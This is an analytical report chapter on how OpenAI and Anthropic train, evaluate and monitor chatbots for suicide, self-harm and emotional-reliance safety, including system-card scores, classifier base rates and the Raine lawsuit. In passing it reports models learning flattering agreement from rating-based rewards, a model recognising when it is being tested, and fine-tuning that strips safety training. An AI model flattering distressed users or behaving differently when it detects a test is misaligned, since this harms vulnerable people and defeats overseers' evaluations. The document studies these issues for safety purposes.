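Unlike a system prompt, post-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the repair also applies when people use the model through the API.

The developer first has to decide what a good reply is. For its October update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, covering psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Each guide describes the signs to look for and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. For example, if someone writes that they would rather talk to AI than to people, ChatGPT should be friendly but encourage them to spend time with others.

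More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network then wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models, analysed the models' behaviour or advised on the approach. A developer can train a model to imitate the ideal replies and use the ratings to reward it for similar ones. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its exact training method.

One common method is to train a second model to predict which of two replies people will prefer. It gives each reply a reward score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

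1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

The two scores should differ by about 2.9 if 95% of clinicians prefer A, but by only about 1.0 if 74% do. The main model then generates replies and is trained to produce higher-scoring ones, so it learns less from comparisons on which clinicians are divided.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply had a correct verdict and clinicians made mistakes independently, 74% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74). A developer could reduce such mistakes by collecting several ratings for each reply. But some of the disagreement is probably about what good care is, which more ratings won't settle, so someone at OpenAI has to choose which view to train the model on.

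Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from OpenAI's updated model and earlier ones. They found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about other mental health problems. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real traffic, although it had added other safeguards at the same time. It also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

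### OpenAI's scores after the October update

The first slip came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 in two versions, Instant for everyday chat and Thinking for harder questions. OpenAI published these scores for them, where 1 means that no reply broke its policies:

| Test | October default model | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.466 | 0.684 |
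| Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 0.950 |

GPT-5.1 Instant failed the mental health test about twice as often as the model it replaced, though it still did far better than the August version. The Thinking versions did well on self-harm, but even the newer one failed the mental health test nearly a third of the time. A company can repair the model most people use and still offer another with safety problems.

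The tests were also changing. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in OpenAI's October addendum and 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 card, which is a larger difference than most of the differences between models.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users that respond to the model's replies and try to draw out bad ones. These "dynamic" tests grade every reply in a conversation, while OpenAI's fixed tests grade only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with policy. The two August models, Sol and the smaller Luna, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August.

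| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

The June update cut self-harm failures from about 15% of replies to 3%, but with Sol they rose to 10%, reversing more than half of the gain. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression. Its fixed self-harm test didn't show the problem because the score barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934.

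OpenAI released the model anyway. It had tested the model with real users and seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it said it would investigate why the two results differed. Both results may be accurate. Few real users press a chatbot as hard as OpenAI's simulated users do, so a weakness that appears only under pressure would hardly change the average rate of undesirable replies, though it could still matter a great deal to those few.

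Sol's 0.901 isn't directly comparable to the roughly 60% that Claude models score on Anthropic's multi-turn test, because OpenAI counts replies and Anthropic counts whole conversations. If every conversation had ten replies and failures were independent, only about 35% of conversations (0.901¹⁰) would have no failure. If the failures were all concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as high as 90%. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by publishing both figures.

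OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test, and better in all six categories for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI had built the protections for teenagers into post-training. It also reported significant gains on conversations that reveal a person is at risk only when read as a whole, like the one with the man asking about a will. OpenAI used the dynamic tests again in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October.

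GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main safety findings from the model's system card, and none of them mentions self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The list does include a regression in resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly offset by changing when the model refuses high-risk requests. A persistent user who wants dangerous information about self-harm may use the same tactics as one who wants help with a cyberattack. Without the model's scores on the self-harm tests, it would therefore be unwise to assume that it kept its predecessor's gains.

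### Did Anthropic keep its promise?

Anthropic's promise is easier to check, because its scores without the system prompt show what training has achieved. The Opus 4.8 figures below come from Anthropic's June card, and the others come from its September card.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Multi-turn self-harm, no prompt | With the app's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
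| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 54% (± 14) | not in the app |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Opus 5's 15-point lead over Mythos 5 is slightly smaller than the combined margin of error of about 17 points, so it may not be real progress. Fable 5.1 then scored 60%, close to Opus 4.8's score in May.

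The scores without a prompt give no good evidence that anything changed. Fable 5 is left out here because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The other five models average about 63% when more precise scores are given more weight. If all five had that same underlying rate, their scores would still differ at least this much by chance nearly half the time.

The test could also have missed a real repair. With about 50 conversations per model, even a rise from 54% to 70% would be within the margin of error. Anthropic would need about 185 conversations per model to cut that margin to 10 points.

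By this measure too, Anthropic still depends heavily on the system prompt. The prompt added 24 points for Opus 4.8, 21 for Opus 5 and 34 for Fable 5.1, and these gains would be smaller if training had fixed the problem.

The transcripts are more encouraging. Compared with Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5.1 suggested fewer substitutes for self-harm, asked more directly about suicidal thoughts, and was more likely to distinguish those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without suicidal intent. It also made no unconditional promises that crisis lines would keep calls confidential. Anthropic observed all this without the prompt, so the model itself had improved.

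But the model still tended to imply that self-harm brings relief, much as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had. It also sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help and made their bad experiences with crisis services sound slightly worse.

The system prompt had also reduced the substitutes more than it reduced the agreement that self-harm helps. If that agreement is part of how the model shows sympathy, raters may like it, and a reward based on their ratings could teach the model to agree. This is only a possible explanation, since Anthropic hasn't described what it changed in training for these models. The improvement in substitutes could even be a by-product of something else.

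Anthropic had therefore partly succeeded by September. It released Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 in November, but the scores above can't show whether either model completed the repair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the card's general summary of how Anthropic trained the model, so that summary doesn't help establish whether the company added new training on self-harm. Finding out whether the repair is complete would require a multi-turn score without the prompt and another reading of the transcripts, with particular attention to statements that self-harm helps.

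### Why a repair can disappear

A developer can reuse the clinicians' replies, the ratings and the tests for a new model, but that model starts with different weights and may learn something different from the same material, so good conduct doesn't automatically carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm regression fits this explanation, though OpenAI has not identified the cause. Anthropic had to deal with substitutes for self-harm in Opus 4.8 and again, in a worse form, in Mythos 5.

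Training for one purpose can also undo training for another. When OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for replies that users liked, it weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The conflict can be less obvious. In Anthropic's tests without a prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign single messages, but it gave harmful replies to risky ones more often than Fable 5 had. In many of these replies, the model declined the request but then gave related practical details, apparently to make a dangerous activity safer. A general push to be useful might explain the change, but a drive to reduce refusals can't explain much of it, because Fable 5 already refused almost no benign messages.

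Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5 on risky single messages. Anthropic traced most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs and a smaller part to disordered eating. Harmful replies about disordered eating rose from 2.1% with Fable 5 to 4.3% with Fable 5.1. Anthropic called the two models comparable, but the 2.2-point difference is well outside the combined margin of about 1.2 points. Some faults in longer conversations about eating became less common in the same release, so a repair in one sensitive domain, or even one kind of conversation, can coincide with a decline in another.

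ChatGPT for Teens may be another example. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the August launch, replies were about half as long and ChatGPT largely stopped asking questions. OpenAI had replaced the default model on 6 August, near the end of the Institute's first round of tests, so some of the "before" tests may already have used the new model. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of general health questions, Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters and those of GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922. Shorter replies are usually an improvement, but a model that learns to be brief may stop asking whether a person is safe. The new instructions for teenagers could equally have caused the changes in ChatGPT's replies.

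Conflicts like these aren't inevitable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra both handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer legitimate ones than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The original developer may also lose control of the repair when other businesses fine-tune the model. Many businesses do this, training a finished model further on their own examples, perhaps to make it sound like their support staff. Fine-tuning changes some of the same weights that hold the safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that a handful of harmful examples could remove much of the models' resistance to harmful requests. Ordinary, harmless examples also weakened it, but less. Those models are now old, and the experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, not how a model supports someone in distress over many messages.

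The second kind of conduct may be easier to damage by accident. A companion app company that fine-tunes a model on its best-rated conversations would repeat OpenAI's mistake with thumbs-up ratings, probably without a team of clinicians to notice. Even if those conversations never mention suicide, they might teach the model to agree with whatever a lonely person says. The score in the original system card would no longer apply to the fine-tuned model, so the company should rerun the multi-turn tests before release and after each further round of training.

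### Does a better score mean better care?

Even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers are all accurate, users may not be getting better support. City AM's *ChatGPT* called OpenAI's October upgrade "an illusion of care". The worry has some basis, because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. If a taxonomy leaves out something important, neither the training nor the test will cover it.

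The October results partly fit this criticism. On OpenAI's automated tests, undesired replies fell by about 90% for mental health and emotional reliance, but clinicians found falls of only about 40%. For self-harm the figures were closer, at about 61% and 52%. However, the automated tests compared the new model with August's GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave fewer undesired replies than August's GPT-5, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even if the automated tests were perfectly accurate. The clinicians also came from the network that had helped OpenAI with the training, so their ratings aren't fully independent.

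A model can also gain marks for habits that don't help anyone. OpenAI found that longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet the criteria. It now deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about six points out of 100. Crisis replies could also score well without being helpful if a grader counts resources and caring phrases without checking whether a frightened person could use them.

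The best evidence against the sceptic is an outside test by Transluce, which found that newer models responded significantly better than older ones to people in obvious crisis. The test covered models released between May 2024 and July 2026. If developers had only learned to pass their own tests, Transluce should have found much less improvement. However, Transluce was not completely independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use their chatbots. This made the simulated users more realistic, but may also have made the test more like the companies' own.

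Transluce also found that newer models still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role play about suicide. This would make sense if training has worked best on the situations it covers most, since a person who describes their own plans through a character in a story may not resemble the users in the training examples.

Broader tests should help with this. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and argues that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad, predefined criteria. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. But because the test is public, any developer can train on it, including OpenAI.

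OpenAI already uses a partial solution for jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model that had not helped produce the training data. Developers could do the same for self-harm by keeping some simulated users and some clinicians out of training. If a model did much better with those used in training than with those kept out, its developer would know that the repair was narrow.

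Even this check is reliable only if a model behaves the same way with real people as it does in tests. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. That finding doesn't come from conversations about self-harm. But a model that can spot a simulated user may treat a real one less carefully, and only real conversations could reveal this.

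## What can monitoring catch after release?

A model that passes its tests will still handle some conversations badly, so developers also monitor live conversations for signs of danger. Classifiers can catch most explicit statements of risk, but they also flag many people who are in no danger. Even a correct flag helps only if the product responds usefully.

### From a flag to an action

Suppose a classifier reads the conversation with the man who asks about a will, and scores it from 0 to 1 for signs of suicide risk. The score might be 0.01 after the email to his manager. His remark about his family might raise it to 0.6, and the question about the will to 0.8. The developer sets a threshold in advance, and the product acts when the score crosses it. A classifier that read each message separately would probably score the question about the will close to zero.

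The mildest response to a flagged conversation is to show a helpline. The product can also switch the conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI reported doing in October 2025. A stronger response is to send the conversation to a human reviewer or alert someone who knows the person.

Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on conversations in the claude.ai app. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A banner then offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for the user's country. The services come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Using verified helplines should reduce the risk of sending people to a disconnected number, as Opus 4.6 did.

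The banner doesn't depend on the model's reply, so it can still help when the reply is poor. But Anthropic describes it only for claude.ai, so people using another company's product built on Claude may not see it. Anthropic's announcement also gives no figures for how many cases the classifier misses.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an opt-in feature that lets an adult user name another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and the contact gets a brief message only if the reviewers share the concern. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour and that the message includes no transcript.

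Telling the user first gives them a chance to reach out on their own terms. However, the feature may miss the people who most need it, such as the man with the will, who has stopped seeing his friends and may have nobody he wants to name. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature isn't an emergency service, and it isn't available in business or education workspaces.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

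Verily, a health technology company, built a classifier to detect mental health crises and tested it in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used AI models to write 1,800 messages. Half described crises, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse, and the other half were ordinary health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. Two clinicians labelled every message, and the researchers compared the classifier's output with those labels.

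Sensitivity is the share of real crises that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other messages that it does not flag. Verily's classifier had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992, with nine missed crises and seven false alarms. The researchers also ran it on 794 mental health messages from an NVIDIA dataset, which clinicians had relabelled, and compared it with two general-purpose safety filters.

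| Classifier | Crises caught, Verily data | False alarms, Verily data | Crises caught, NVIDIA data | False alarms, NVIDIA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's safety filter | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

On the outside data, Verily's classifier still caught nearly every crisis, but its false alarm rate was about 18 times as high as on Verily's own messages, probably because those messages were easy to tell apart. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and non-crisis messages such as questions about insurance bills were hard to mistake for a crisis. The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels (a kappa of 0.99), which also suggests there were few hard cases.

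The comparison with the other two filters is not entirely fair, because neither covers all of Verily's crisis categories. NVIDIA's filter had an advantage on the NVIDIA data because its developers had trained it on some of that data. Most of the researchers, including both clinicians who labelled the Verily messages, work for Verily and own shares in it.

Recognising a crisis is also easier than identifying its type. Verily's classifier made at least one category error in 88 of the 898 messages it flagged. Someone who is being abused may need a different service from someone who is suicidal, so a product that chose its helpline by category would sometimes offer the wrong one.

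All the messages were in English, and each stood alone, so the results provide little information about conversations in which danger emerges gradually. Nelson and colleagues expect performance to drop in such conversations.

### Why most flags are wrong

As the earlier example of 100,000 users showed, most of a good classifier's flags can be wrong when it looks for something rare. The share that are right is

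*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of people truly at risk, *s* is the share of them the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. Suppose that 0.15% of people are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate. If the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the result is

(0.0015 × 0.95) / (0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.125,

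or one flag in eight. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag about 143, miss seven or eight and wrongly flag nearly 1,000.

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly improve that ratio. Even if the classifier caught all of them, only about 13% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 59%, because nearly everyone screened is not at risk.

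By the same formula, at a prevalence of 0.15%, about one flag in six would be correct with the false alarm rate from Verily's own data, but only about one in a hundred with the rate from the NVIDIA data. Nelson and colleagues projected that 71.6% of flags would be correct on their own data, but they assumed that 2% of messages were crises, which might suit a mental health clinic's app better than a general chatbot. They still concluded that people need to check the alerts.

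Whether one in eight is good enough depends on the action. An action is worthwhile if it helps the one person at risk more than it harms the seven who are not. A banner easily meets this standard, because most of the seven will ignore it. The main danger is that people who see it too often stop noticing it.

If the response were instead a call to the police, seven of every eight visits would go to people who were not at risk, some of whom might be frightened or hurt. The visit might also leave the person who was at risk worse off, and people who already fear such visits would have more reason to hide what they are thinking.

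An alert to a parent falls somewhere in between. Many parents would accept several false alarms to learn of one real crisis, but their child might stop confiding in anyone after the first false alarm. If the parent is abusive, the alert could itself put the child in danger. Products that alert parents, as ChatGPT does for linked teen accounts, therefore need stronger evidence for an alert than for a banner.

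Raising the threshold makes each flag stronger evidence of risk. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 60% of people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the rest. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 90 correctly and about 10 by mistake. It would also miss 60 people at risk, so the product should keep the lower threshold for the banner and use the higher one for stronger actions.

Human reviewers can't check every low-threshold flag on a service as large as ChatGPT. Of 800 million weekly users, the classifier in the example would flag about 9 million each week. At five minutes per person, checking them all would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers, so a company has to choose which cases its reviewers see.

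### Carrying warning signs into later conversations

Suppose a man writes on Monday that his family would be better off without him, then opens a new chat on Thursday to ask about a will. Nothing in the second conversation suggests danger. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs like Monday's message from one conversation to another.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, currently suicide, self-harm or harm to others. With the note from Monday, ChatGPT could answer the question about the will and ask the man how he is.

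OpenAI tested the notes and the related training on conversations designed to be difficult. When the warning signs appeared in a separate conversation, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%. ChatGPT can already see earlier messages in a single conversation, so the 39% is better evidence than the 50% for the effect of the notes themselves.

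These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting scores. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would still be a poor result, or from 60% to 90%.

Statistics give good reason to expect some benefit. In the example above, a person flagged once has about a 12.5% chance of being truly at risk, up from 0.15% before the flag. If the same classifier flagged them again, and its errors on the two occasions were independent, the chance would rise to about 93%. But the errors often won't be independent. For example, a novelist working on a book about suicide could trigger a false alarm every evening for months.

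Errors in a note can carry over too. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for mistakes, and an average doesn't show how serious they were. For example, a note might record a fictional character's plan as the user's own. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, at least in ordinary chats.

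The notes also raise a privacy problem, because a record that someone seemed suicidal is among the most sensitive information a company can hold. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory and personalisation does not turn off safety features that use earlier context. OpenAI's announcement does not say how long notes are kept or describe any way for people to read, correct or delete them.

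OpenAI has a reason not to let people switch the notes off, since someone who has decided to die might use that option. But it could publish how long it keeps the notes and let people challenge mistakes in them. Otherwise, a person who wrote one dark joke may not know why ChatGPT has become more cautious.

### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored each of his messages in real time and flagged 377 for self-harm. It scored 181 of these above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

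The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, even though ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text. It also alleges that the systems scored the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm despite months of earlier warnings.

If these figures are correct, the rare-event problem doesn't justify doing nothing. A single flag may well be a mistake, but 23 high-confidence flags on one account are very unlikely to all be mistakes. Even a cautious rule, such as sending an account to a human reviewer after several flags above 90% confidence, would probably have caught this one.

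The remedy is less clear. The complaint faults OpenAI for not ending the conversations, whereas Saltz and Leibowicz warn that abandoning a person in crisis may itself do harm. Bringing in a human helper would have addressed both concerns, but OpenAI had no way to do this at the time.

In the complaint, the family also uses OpenAI's own test results to argue that its single-prompt tests created an illusion of safety. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a multi-turn version. The two tests also used different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

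Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the suit, called the death a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

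Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times while OpenAI's systems did nothing further. If so, the product detected the danger and kept giving a response that wasn't working. That would not prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which is for the court to decide.

The case is still unresolved. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with similar suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve suits in all, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could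 last years.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would probably have to prove negligence. The answer could affect how much developers spend on monitoring.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, the gap between detecting risk and acting on it remained a year after Adam Raine's death. Eight state attorneys general also filed cases against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety.

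### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm before offering a companion chatbot. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details online. New York's law on AI companions also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

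It is unclear whether the California law covers ChatGPT or Claude. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, which could easily describe either. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. However, a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with apps explicitly marketed as companions.

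Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

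The number of referrals will be a poor measure of safety. A rise could mean that a company caught more people in danger or that it showed more banners to people who were fine. The count also leaves out the cases the company missed. Another reporting rule could encourage bad practice. It requires operators to describe how they prohibit chatbot responses "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user", and a cautious company might respond by stopping its chatbot from discussing suicide at all.

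According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It also required regular independent audits, which could have looked for missed cases. The final law contains none of these requirements. Mock and Parham report that two bills proposed in Congress, the KIDS Act and the SAFE KIDS Act, would require annual independent audits of child safety.

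### Do missed cases become tests?

Real conversations have influenced some tests, including Transluce's, but there is little published evidence of a regular process for using them this way. The conversations in Anthropic's prefilling test came from users who chose to share them, not from the classifier. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but does not explain whether failures found by monitoring shaped those tests.

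Tests built only from flagged conversations would miss the same problems as the developer's classifier. If the classifier never recognised a private code for self-harm, like the one clinicians found in the audit of Ash, no test case would contain such a code.

In the earlier example, the classifier missed seven or eight of the nearly 99,000 people it did not flag, so reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 13,000 people's conversations to find one missed case. They could reduce the reading by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold. They could also read the earlier conversations of people the classifier eventually flagged, looking for signs it had missed. With proper privacy protections, clinicians could use those signs to create new simulated users, and developers could test the next model with them before release.
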